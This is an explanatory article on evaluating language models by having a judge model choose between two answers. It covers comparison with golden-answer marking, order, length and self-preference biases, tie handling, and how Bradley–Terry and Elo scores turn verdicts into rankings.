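# Evaluating language models by pairwise answer selection: consistency, cost and agreement with golden answers

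## What pairwise answer selection is and how it differs from marking against golden answers

Pairwise answer selection is a method of evaluating language models in which one model, the *judge*, reads a question and two *candidate answers*, usually written by two other models, and picks the better answer. Its *verdict* is the first answer, the second answer or, where the instructions allow it, a tie. Thousands of verdicts are combined to rank the models that wrote the answers by strength. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to know the right answers. Many of the questions people ask language models have no right answer written down, and some have no right answer at all.

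The older way to test a model is to mark its answers against *golden answers*, reference answers that the test's makers fixed in advance as correct. The model's score is its accuracy, the share of its answers that agree with the golden answers.

### One question, three evaluations

Suppose two models get the question "How many edges does a cube have?" Model A answers 12. Model B answers 8, four around the top face and four around the bottom.

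The golden answer is 12, so A gets the mark and B doesn't. A few lines of code can do this marking. Longer answers can express the same correct point in many wordings, so evaluators often give a language model the golden answer and ask whether the candidate answer matches it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested this on difficult problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. It measured how well each way of marking agreed with the true marks using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The large model DeepSeek v3 reached 0.98 as a matcher, and a Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97.

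In *direct judging*, the judge sees the question and a single answer, with no golden answer or rival answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. For the cube, it has to know the number of edges or work it out. On the same MATH responses, DeepSeek v3's agreement was only 0.72 when it judged directly. Matching isn't always easier, as Chandak and colleagues point out. If a question asks for any graph that contains a cycle, checking whether an answer has one is simple, but establishing that two graphs are the same can be very hard.

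Direct judging estimates accuracy, and the estimate can be far off. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B mark answers to SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Of the responses that attempted an answer, Gemma marked 91.3% correct. The three weakest models were right between 4.4% and 10.9% of the time, yet Gemma marked only 7.6% to 21.6% of their answers wrong, which would put each model's accuracy above 78%.

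In pairwise selection the judge sees the cube question with both answers. Remeli and Hardt asked the judge which answer it is "more confident in that it answers the question correctly". The judge only has to compare the answers, so it might notice that B left out the vertical edges without ever having counted the edges of a cube. A judge might therefore be able to rank models on questions it can't reliably answer itself, and Remeli and Hardt did find rankings close to the accuracy order on four of their five benchmarks.

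However, pairwise selection gives only a relative order. Suppose a third model, C, answers that a cube has 6 edges. If the judge prefers B to C, the verdict looks exactly like the verdict that A beats B, although B and C are both wrong. The top-ranked model may therefore be right nearly always or hardly ever. Remeli and Hardt list this among the limits of the method, which "does not detect collective incompetence". In almost 58% of their comparisons, the two answers were both correct or both incorrect, so the judge could not choose between them on correctness.

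A prompt can also combine a reference solution with a choice between two answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct. With a reference solution in the prompt, it did so in 3. When given only the question, GPT-4 could solve at least one of the problems it had misjudged, so the candidate answers, which can help a judge, had misled it.

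### The models that write and the model that judges

A verdict can be used to evaluate both the models that wrote the answers and the judge that compared them. When a judge prefers model A's answer to model B's, the verdict counts in favour of A. If a golden answer shows that A was right, the verdict also counts in favour of the judge. Most leaderboards use verdicts to evaluate the models that wrote the answers. *JudgeBench* (2024) evaluates the judges instead, by keeping the prompt fixed, changing the model that does the judging and comparing the results.

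Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, also evaluate the judge rather than the models that wrote the answers, but they use no golden answers. They had 24 judges choose between answers from 35 models, most of which were not among the judges. A *matchup* is all the comparisons one judge makes between the same two models across questions. A judge's Consistency score rises as it favours the same model more regularly within each matchup, and they propose the score as a cheap estimate of how capable the judge is.

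Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* that the judge with the most correct verdicts does not always produce the best ranking. This can happen when a judge's errors consistently favour one model. For example, suppose model A has the better answer on 55% of questions and model B on 45%. A judge that errs at random on 30% of pairs will prefer A in 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 52% of them, which narrows A's lead but keeps it ahead. A judge that errs on only 10% of pairs, but always in B's favour, will prefer A in 45% of them and rank B first.

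### Origins

Pairwise comparison is much older than language models. The psychometrician L. L. Thurstone formalized it mathematically in 1927 in his law of comparative judgment, as a way to measure things that have no physical scale, such as attitudes and preferences.

Machine translation took up the idea for a similar reason, since a sentence has many good translations and no single one can serve as the key. *Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Through Binary System Comparisons* (Vilar, Leusch and colleagues, 2007) proposed that human judges compare two translated sentences at a time. The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), the field's main annual contest, collected its comparisons in batches, according to *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme, 2014). An annotator saw the source sentence, a human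 reference translation and five machine translations, and ranked the five from best to worst, which yielded ten pairs. The reference resembled a golden answer, but annotators used it to help them compare the translations rather than to mark each one.

In 2017, WMT stopped using relative ranking as its main format and asked annotators to score each translation from 0 to 100 instead, as Knowles (2021) recounts in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*. Relative ranking could not show how close a good system came to a perfect translation. It also had a known bias against systems that annotators happened to compare with the human reference, and in favour of those they compared with weak systems. Absolute scoring did not fully remove this problem. WMT adjusted each annotator's scores to a common scale, and Knowles showed in simulations that a system's rank could still depend on the quality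 of the other translations the same annotator had scored.

Language models came into use as judges on a large scale in 2023. That year, Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put one question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Chatbot Arena gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month. Strong judges such as GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Researchers took longer to study the separate question of whether judges pick the correct answer.

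### Where models judge pairs today

Two widely used rankings, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, grew out of this work. Both save effort by comparing every model's answers with those of one fixed model, called the *anchor*. In the versions that Gao and colleagues examined, the AlpacaEval judge picks a winner, while the Arena-Hard judge uses a five-point scale from much worse to much better. Both rankings correlated at around 0.95 with the human votes on Chatbot Arena. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* describes how an automated pipeline picked Arena-Hard's 500 prompts from large collections of real user requests. Arena-Hard 2.0, with new prompts, followed in 2025.

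By late 2026 the method had spread from chat to office work. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test in which models produce documents, spreadsheets and similar files for tasks from 44 occupations. Its Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength borrowed from chess, come from blind pairwise comparisons, according to the firm's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. An earlier version used a single judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to the news report *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, which uses a panel of judges on 220 tasks and fixes the rating of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. The scale needs a reference point because pairwise verdicts determine only the differences between ratings.

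In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) also described AA-Briefcase, a test that combines pairwise grading with a rubric, a list of points that an answer should satisfy. Its rating feeds into the firm's overall index. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, the conversion subtracts 500 from the Elo rating, divides the result by 2000 and limits it to between 0 and 1, so a rating of 1500 becomes 0.5. That figure records only how the model fared against other models, so it is not equivalent to a mark of 50% in an exam. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still uses human voters, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists new models as late as October.

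### Win rates and the comparison of rankings

The simplest summary of a set of verdicts is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons that a model wins, with each tie counting as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

Suppose A and B are compared 20 times, and A wins 11, loses 5 and ties 4. With each tie counted as half a win, A's win rate is (11 + 2) / 20 = 0.65, and B's is (5 + 2) / 20 = 0.35. Until 2011, WMT counted a tie as a full win for both sides, which would give A 0.75 and B 0.45, a total of more than 1. In 2012 and 2013 it left ties out, which would give A 11/16, or about 0.69. Sakaguchi and colleagues object to leaving ties out, because two systems that nearly always tie are probably about equally good, and a ranking ought to reflect that.

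They also point out that, with all these ratios, a model can earn a high win rate by happening to face weak opponents. Bradley–Terry scores correct for this by fitting a strength to each model from all the verdicts together.

Once there is a ranking, someone will want to know how closely it agrees with another one, for instance the order of the same models by accuracy. The usual measures work on pairs of models. A pair is concordant if both rankings put its members in the same order and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

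Kendall's tau: τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall distance: (1 − τ) / 2 = D / (C + D)

The Kendall distance is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by accuracy and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 by pairwise verdicts, the rankings agree on nine of the ten pairs and disagree on one, so τ = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8 and the Kendall distance is 0.1. Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and a distance of 0, reversed rankings have a tau of −1 and a distance of 1, and unrelated rankings have a tau near 0 and a distance near 0.5. Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on rank positions instead of scores, and it is 0.9 in the five-model example.

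These measures can weigh the same mistakes differently. In an example from Remeli and Hardt, one ranking of ten models drops the best model to sixth place and another swaps five pairs of neighbours. Both rankings have 5 discordant pairs out of 45, so both have a Kendall distance of 0.11. Spearman correlation squares the displacements, so it is lower for the first ranking (0.82) than for the second (0.94). Neither measure gives extra weight to the top of the table, where most readers look. Both can also indicate good agreement mainly because strong and weak models are easy to tell apart, so Gao and colleagues computed a separate tau on only the pairs of models with close human ratings.

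### Consistency, convergence and validity

Discussions of pairwise evaluation often confuse three properties. A judge is *consistent* if it gives the same verdict whenever it compares the same pair, including when the order of the two answers is swapped. A ranking has *converged* if more comparisons no longer change it. A ranking is *valid* if it agrees with whatever it is supposed to measure, such as accuracy or human preference.

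A judge that always picked the longer answer would never contradict itself, and with enough questions its ranking of the models would become stable. But it would be ranking them by answer length, and more comparisons would not reveal the fault. Only an outside reference, such as golden answers or human votes, could do that.

Suppose a judge picks the better of two models' answers 60% of the time and the worse 40%, at random. If it sees the same pair twice, it gives the same verdict only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, barely more often than a coin flip would. After 20 comparisons the better model is behind about one time in eight, but after 200 it is behind less than one time in 500. Even a judge this inconsistent produces a valid ranking, provided that its errors are random and the evaluator can pay for enough verdicts.

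Real judges fall between these two. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of very similar answers in both orders, and its verdicts agreed in 65.0% of cases. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised this to 77.5%. The team still left the examples out of its main experiments, partly because they made the prompts four times as expensive and partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

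A small experiment by the researcher Caspar Oesterheld, *A preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure*, suggests the same, although it used ratings of single texts instead of pairs. Models rated written critiques and then reworded versions of them. Across 32 models, those that rated the critiques less accurately also tended to be less consistent, but the correlation was only 0.38, and it fell to 0.19 when he included one outlier. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and fairly weak model, was among the most consistent.

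## Asking a model to choose: prompts, answer order, ties and known biases

For each comparison, an evaluator pastes the question and two stored answers into a template that labels the answers 1 and 2, and a short program extracts the verdict from the judge model's reply. The result can depend on what the evaluator asks about the answers, which answer the evaluator puts first and which replies the evaluator accepts.

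### Two prompts

Remeli and Hardt only warn the judge that the answers may be wrong and ask which one it is more confident is correct, "1 or 2?". The judge can't declare a tie.

Ramaswamy and colleagues split the task into two calls. In the first, the judge receives the user's question and both answers and writes one paragraph on which answer is better. The criteria are how well the answer follows the user's instructions, and its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The researchers also instruct the judge to ignore the length and order of the answers, and not to answer the question. In the second call, the judge receives only the paragraph and replies with 1 or 2 for the answer that the paragraph favours, or 0 for no preference.

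The team needed two calls because the weaker judges often misunderstood the task when they got it all at once. Some tried to answer the user's question and others elaborated on the prompt, so neither gave a verdict. The second call only extracts a preference, so it can't correct a paragraph that favours the wrong answer.

The two prompts also define "better" differently. Suppose both models say that a cube has 12 edges, but one also lists the edges in three groups of four. Under Ramaswamy and colleagues' criteria, the judge could reasonably prefer the fuller answer. Remeli and Hardt ask only about correctness, so the judge has little basis for preferring either answer.

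### The order of the answers

A judge's verdict often depends on which answer comes first. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that judges strongly favoured the first answer, though more capable judges did so less. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance.

Judges can also favor the second answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on a collection of summaries and found 329 cases in which GPT-4o-mini's verdict depended on the order. In 273 of them it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in only 27 whichever came first. Claude Haiku 4.5 favored the second summary even more strongly, while DeepSeek V4 Flash showed almost no preference for either position.

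The layout of the prompt may be part of the explanation. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, placing the article either before or after the two summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek V3.1 chose whichever summary came first, in both orders, on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. An evaluator therefore can't use the bias measured with one prompt to correct the results from a different one.

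Asking a model twice with the answers in the same order doesn't reveal order bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found two that repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but had a severe order bias.

The standard remedy is to ask about each pair twice, with the answers swapped. If the judge must choose one answer, there are four possible pairs of verdicts:

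| Verdict with A's answer first | Verdict with B's answer first | Answers preferred | Result for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | second | A, then A | win |
| second | first | B, then B | loss |
| first | first | A, then B | tie |
| second | second | B, then A | tie |

The last two rows are *order flips*, where the judge favoured a different answer when the answers swapped places. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends counting a win only if both orders agree, and *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) followed the same rule. This requires twice as many calls to the judge.

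If the judge is allowed to answer "tie", it may choose A in one order and call a tie in the other. The strict rule counts this as a tie, worth 0.5 to A. Counting the two verdicts as separate comparisons gives A one win and one tie, a win rate of 0.75. If the judge chooses A in one order and B in the other, A gets 0.5 under both methods.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, average the probabilities the judge assigns to its two possible replies over both orders. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6 and A wins, even though the verdict flips with the order. Averaging takes into account how strong each preference was, but these probabilities aren't available for some models.

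Evaluators can also balance the order across a matchup, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did, by running the same number of comparisons in each order. A judge that always picks the first answer then gives each model half the wins. Without balancing, that judge could seem perfectly consistent because the same model always came first. Balancing doesn't require comparing the answers to every question in both orders, but if each question is judged in only one order, the evaluator can't tell which verdicts the order decided.

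Recording an order flip as a tie suggests that the two answers were about equally good. Zarei and colleagues found little support for this when they measured how similar the summaries in each pair were. Pairs on which a judge flipped were hardly more alike than pairs on which it chose the same summary twice (0.876 against 0.868, where 1 means identical). Pairs that a judge called equal in both orders were somewhat more alike than pairs on which it chose a summary both times (0.893 against 0.865). Similar wording isn't the same as equal quality, but these results are a reason to record the two kinds of tie separately.

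### Forced choice or ties

Ramaswamy and colleagues allowed ties because they expected arbitrary choices between comparable answers to increase the variance of a judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge prefers model A in 10 of 20 comparisons and can't separate the answers in the other 10. If ties are allowed and count as half a win, A's win rate is (10 + 5) / 20 = 0.75. If the judge has to pick at random in the unclear cases, A's win rate is still 0.75 on average, but it varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.08. The Consistency score depends only on the win rates, so allowing ties should barely change it as long as the forced choices are random. If those choices depend on something else, such as answer length, they can bias the win rate.

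Forced choice can be useful because even a faint preference may contain information. Remeli and Hardt found that the more accurate model tended to win even when both answers were correct or both were wrong. Recording these pairs as ties would have lost that information.

Judges also differ greatly in how often they declare a tie. In Zarei and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini answered "Equal" in up to 26% of its verdicts and DeepSeek V3.1 almost never did, although both compared the same summaries. Adding the "Equal" option to a plain prompt made judges switch from one summary to the other less often when the order was reversed, in seven of eight settings. But the total share of pairs whose verdict changed with the order rose in six of the eight, because judges often chose a summary in one order and "Equal" in the other. With the article first, adding the option raised the share of DeepSeek V3.1's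 verdicts that went to the first summary from 75.6% to 84.5%, even though the model answered "Equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs.

The option worked better when the judges first analyzed the summaries in writing on each of several criteria. Their verdicts then depended less on the order of the summaries in all eight settings, but they named the same winner twice in only 9% to 29% of cases. An evaluator who wants a ranking would need many more comparisons to get the same number of clear wins.

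A written rubric like this one defines "better". Zarei and colleagues asked for separate verdicts on consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. The judges often found two summaries equally fluent but had much more trouble judging informativeness, because two summaries of the same length can leave out different facts. A single overall verdict hides this difference. With a rubric, though, the evaluator must decide how much each criterion counts.

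Order can also affect scoring with rubrics. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines judges that score one answer at a time by picking from a list of possible scores. The order of the list can influence the score, and so can the order of the criteria when a prompt contains several. As a remedy similar to swapping answers, the paper proposes rotating the list so that every score appears equally often in every position, then combining the results.

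### Pairs or separate scores

An evaluator could avoid swapping answers by having the judge score each answer on its own and then comparing the scores. This also takes fewer judgments when there are many answers. Scoring ten answers takes ten judgments, while comparing every pair once takes 45.

The trouble is that separate scores often fail to distinguish answers to the same question. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each, all written by versions of Meta's Llama. GPT-5 scored every answer separately from 0 to 100. The correlation between its scores and reference scores for the same answers was 0.47, which many teams would accept. Landesberg then used GPT-5's scores to select the best of the four answers to each prompt and measured how much this improved on a random pick:

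recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

Selection recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain over a random pick. In an example from the paper, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick has an expected quality of 0.74, and recovering 21% of the possible gain would raise it to just under 0.78.

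The two figures differ so much because most of the variation was between prompts. Some prompts got poor answers from every model, and a judge can achieve a good overall correlation by giving all those answers low scores, without identifying the best one. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt received the same score in 67% of comparisons.

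Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare answers directly on 7,000 pairs, with ties allowed. Ties fell from 59.8% with separate scores to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The set included 500 easy pairs with one deliberately bad answer, which raised the overall figures. But GPT-5 also chose with 78.5% accuracy on the pairs where its separate scores had tied and the reference scores had not, so it could often tell apart answers it had scored the same.

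The advantage disappeared in a smaller test that compared all six pairs among four answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on 100 prompts, comparing pairs recovered 12.3% of the possible gain and scoring each answer separately recovered 26.2%, although comparing pairs used 2.4 times as many tokens. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, comparing pairs recovered 68.6% and separate scoring 79.8%. That 79.8% is almost four times GPT-5's result on the 5,000 prompts, so the exact numbers from such small samples mean little. Still, better choices between two answers evidently don't guarantee a better choice among four.

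Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Comparative Trap* that seeing two answers side by side makes a judge pay more attention to how they look. They used 319 pairs from LLMBar, a test set in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks good but departs from it. For ordinary pairs, they used 1,131 human judgments from MT-Bench. Each judge either chose between the answers or scored them separately, with the higher score winning. The table shows, for four of the judges, the percentage of pairs on which each agreed with the human label.

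| Judge | LLMBar, separate scores | LLMBar, side by side | MT-Bench, separate scores | MT-Bench, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Side-by-side judging did worse than separate scoring on every row for the misleading pairs and better on every row for the ordinary ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance on the misleading pairs when it saw both answers. The MT-Bench comparison slightly disadvantages separate scoring, because the scores were whole numbers and could easily tie. But side-by-side judging also did better on 358 ordinary chat pairs with finer scores and no ties, by 93.9% to 90.2% for GPT-4o.

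One instruction in LLMBar is to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The first answer lists many applications, from self-driving cars to fraud detection, and the second describes a single robot vacuum cleaner. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the list for its breadth, although the instruction was to give one example. Judges often noticed such faults but still chose the worse answer. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that had led to a wrong verdict and found that 64 correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer.

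Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge write an assessment of each answer without seeing the other, and only then choose. This raised accuracy on the misleading pairs from 36.1% to 54.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 85.9% to 86.2% for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 37.6% when it wrote similar assessments with both answers in view, so most of its gain came from assessing them separately. Asking GPT-4o for reasons before a side-by-side choice lowered its accuracy to 83.1%. The paragraph of reasons in Ramaswamy and colleagues' prompt therefore helps to get usable verdicts from weak judges, but probably does little to stop a judge from choosing the more impressive-looking answer.

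Pairwise comparison seems better when the answers are close in quality and the evaluator needs only their order. Separate scores are safer when a model may have learned to write answers that merely look good, or when there are too many answers to compare every pair. The harm from side-by-side judging shrank from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o. Judges in 2026 are much stronger, so the harm on pairs like these may now be small.

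### Length and self-preference

Judges tend to prefer longer answers. When Zarei and colleagues had four models summarize articles without strictly controlling length, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, even though the summaries differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. They then sent summaries back for revision until nearly all were within 10% of a target length. The average difference fell to about one word, and the longer summary's win rate fell to 57%.

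The 74% probably overstates the bias, since a longer summary may also contain more of the article. Using a single pairwise rubric, Norman and colleagues found a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 of their judges, while two of the judges had order biases above 0.10. The size of the length bias evidently depends on the task and prompt as well as the judge.

When evaluators can't control the length of the answers, they usually correct for it statistically. Remeli and Hardt add each answer's length and its number of headings, lists and bold passages to the statistical model that estimates strengths from verdicts. If longer answers win 74% of comparisons between equally strong language models, their odds of winning are 0.74 to 0.26, or about 2.8 to 1. The fitted statistical model attributes this advantage to length and not to the strength of the language models that write more. This can overcorrect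 if good language models write longer answers because they include more useful information.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is harder to measure because a good model's answers may deserve to win. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each judge's verdicts with the combined verdicts of three other models. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B. The three other models gave them 54.5%, so Qwen2.5 72B did not overrate itself. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, overestimated its own win rate by 41.7 percentage points, while the 14-billion-parameter version overestimated its own by only 2.1 points.

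Small models may look the most biased here because they are poor judges. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones picks its own about half the time, however poor it is. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this using only cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one. The study replaced that answer with another model's answer that had also lost, and measured whether the judge had favoured its own answer more than the replacement.

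On Chen and colleagues' data, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model favoured its own inferior answers with an average probability of 49.8%, but it favoured the replacements just as much, so it showed no self-preference. The 14-billion-parameter version still favoured its own answers by 9.2 percentage points and the 32-billion version by 11.9, so the larger models, which had appeared less biased, were more biased than the small one. Across all the experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, uncertainty about hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

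The simplest precaution against self-preference is not to let a model judge its own answers, but a judge may also favour models from the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence of this family preference even when judges use rubrics. Remeli and Hardt correct for it by including in their statistical model whether an answer comes from the judge's own family. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, GPT-5.1 judged pairs in which it had written both answers, so self-preference could not favour either side.

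Evaluators can also try to hide which model wrote an answer. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference. But self-preference returned when they removed more of the stylistic differences between the two answers. They suggest that judges may also recognize their own answers by features deeper than wording.

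## From single choices to a ranking

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests between two sides, corrects win rates for opponents' strength. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Newman (2022) recounts in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Each language model i gets a single score, θi. The probability that i beats j depends only on the difference between their scores:

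P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(θj − θi))

Models with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a win probability of 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

The evaluator doesn't know the scores, so a computer searches for the ones that make the observed verdicts most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. Suppose a judge compares three models, ten times per pair. A beats B in 7 of 10, B beats C in 7 of 10, and A beats C in 8 of 10. For any choice of scores, the probability of these thirty verdicts is

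P(A beats B)⁷ × P(B beats A)³ × P(B beats C)⁷ × P(C beats B)³ × P(A beats C)⁸ × P(C beats A)²

Only differences between scores matter, so we can set B's score to 0. A did as well against B as B did against C, so C must be as far below B as A is above it. Call that distance a. Setting the derivative of the likelihood to zero shows that, at the maximum, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A won 15 of its 20 comparisons, so

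10 / (1 + exp(−a)) + 10 / (1 + exp(−2a)) = 15

The solution is a ≈ 0.756, which puts A at 0.756 and C at −0.756.

With more models there is no such shortcut, but Newman gives a simple procedure that starts every model's strength, exp(θ), at 1. Each step multiplies a model's strength by the ratio of its weighted wins to its weighted losses. Each win is weighted by the current probability that the opponent would have won, and each loss by the probability that the model itself would have won, so unexpected results count most. At the start every weight is one half, so A's ratio is 7.5 / 2.5 and its strength rises to 3. That is too high. A's five losses are now less expected and get more weight, so the next step lowers its strength to 1.89. If all three models change together, A's strength then goes to 2.24 and 2.09 and settles at 2.13, which is exp(0.756).

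Leaderboards usually convert the scores to the scale of Elo chess ratings. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gives the usual formula:

Elo = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × θ

One unit of θ is about 174 Elo points, so each step in the example is about 131 points. A gets 1631, B 1500 and C 1369. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

The fitted scores don't reproduce the win rates exactly:

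| Matchup | Observed win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| B against C | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| A against C | 0.80 | 0.82 |

If the scores exactly matched A's 70% win rate against B and B's 70% win rate against C, they would imply that A beats C 84% of the time. A won only 80%, so the scores can't match all three win rates exactly. Three models have three pairwise win rates but only two independent score differences, and 12 models have 66 win rates but only 11 independent differences. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that this simplification has a limit, since no set of scores can describe models that beat one another in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors.

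The original formula does not account for ties. The usual solution is to count a tie as half a win for each side, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* does.

If A wins every comparison, a higher score for A always makes the verdicts more probable, so its best score is infinite. More generally, finite best scores exist only if, for every way of dividing the models into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. To avoid this problem, Newman assumes in advance that a model's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This has the same effect as giving every model one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. A model that won 10 out of 10 against such an opponent would then have odds of 11 to 1, which puts it about 417 Elo points ahead. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* instead subtracts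 a small penalty for large scores from the quantity it maximizes.

### Why not ordinary Elo

Many leaderboards call their scores Elo ratings when they are really Bradley–Terry scores on the Elo scale. The two methods use the same curve to turn a rating difference into a win probability, but ordinary Elo updates the ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

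The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how far one game can move a rating. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives typical chess values for K of 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices.

The Elo ratings produced by A's 7 wins and 3 losses against B depend on the order of the comparisons. If both models start at 1500 and K is 32, A finishes 43 points ahead when it wins the first seven and loses the last three, but 127 points ahead when it loses the first three and wins the last seven. A Bradley–Terry fit to these ten verdicts gives A a lead of 147 points in any order. If A instead won six comparisons and then lost four, Elo would put it about 6 points behind B, even though it won more comparisons.

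Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes, but not for stored answers, which stay the same and are sent to the judge in an arbitrary order. Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models and shuffled the same results into different orders. The better model's lead was stable when it won 60% of the time, but a single sequence often failed to separate models that were nearly equal. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 shuffles stabilized them, but a Bradley–Terry fit makes the shuffling unnecessary.

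Remeli and Hardt compared four ways of turning the same verdicts into a ranking. Averaged over their five benchmarks, Kendall's tau with the accuracy ranking was 0.79 for Bradley–Terry, 0.77 for both win rates and TrueSkill (a probabilistic extension of Elo), and 0.72 for Elo itself. Elo scored higher than Bradley–Terry on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (0.87 against 0.82). But that ranking had only ten models, so the difference is equivalent to Elo putting one more pair of models in the same order as the accuracy ranking.

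Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) found some evidence in Elo's favour in *Ranking Unraveled*, which tested Elo and Bradley–Terry on 244,978 Chatbot Arena comparisons among 57 models. In sets of three models where voters mostly preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, Bradley–Terry kept that order in 77% of cases and Elo in 68%. However, Elo was better at predicting votes the researchers had held back, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.90 against 0.82. They blame the uneven data, in which some models had over 30,000 comparisons and others fewer than 1,000, and say that Bradley–Terry overestimated the strongest models. On a smaller dataset with nearly equal numbers, both methods scored 0.87. An evaluator who pays a judge can choose the comparisons and keep the numbers equal, so Bradley–Terry's weakness on uneven data matters more for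 public voting sites.

Recent studies mostly use Bradley–Terry instead of Elo, or report both, as *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) does. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses plain win rates because both methods assume that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C.

### Correcting for bias in the same equation

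A computer can fit the Bradley–Terry model as a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two outcomes will occur. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, turns each comparison into a row of numbers with one column per model. The model whose answer comes first gets 1, the model whose answer comes second gets −1, and the rest get 0. The regression then finds one coefficient per column, which is that model's score.

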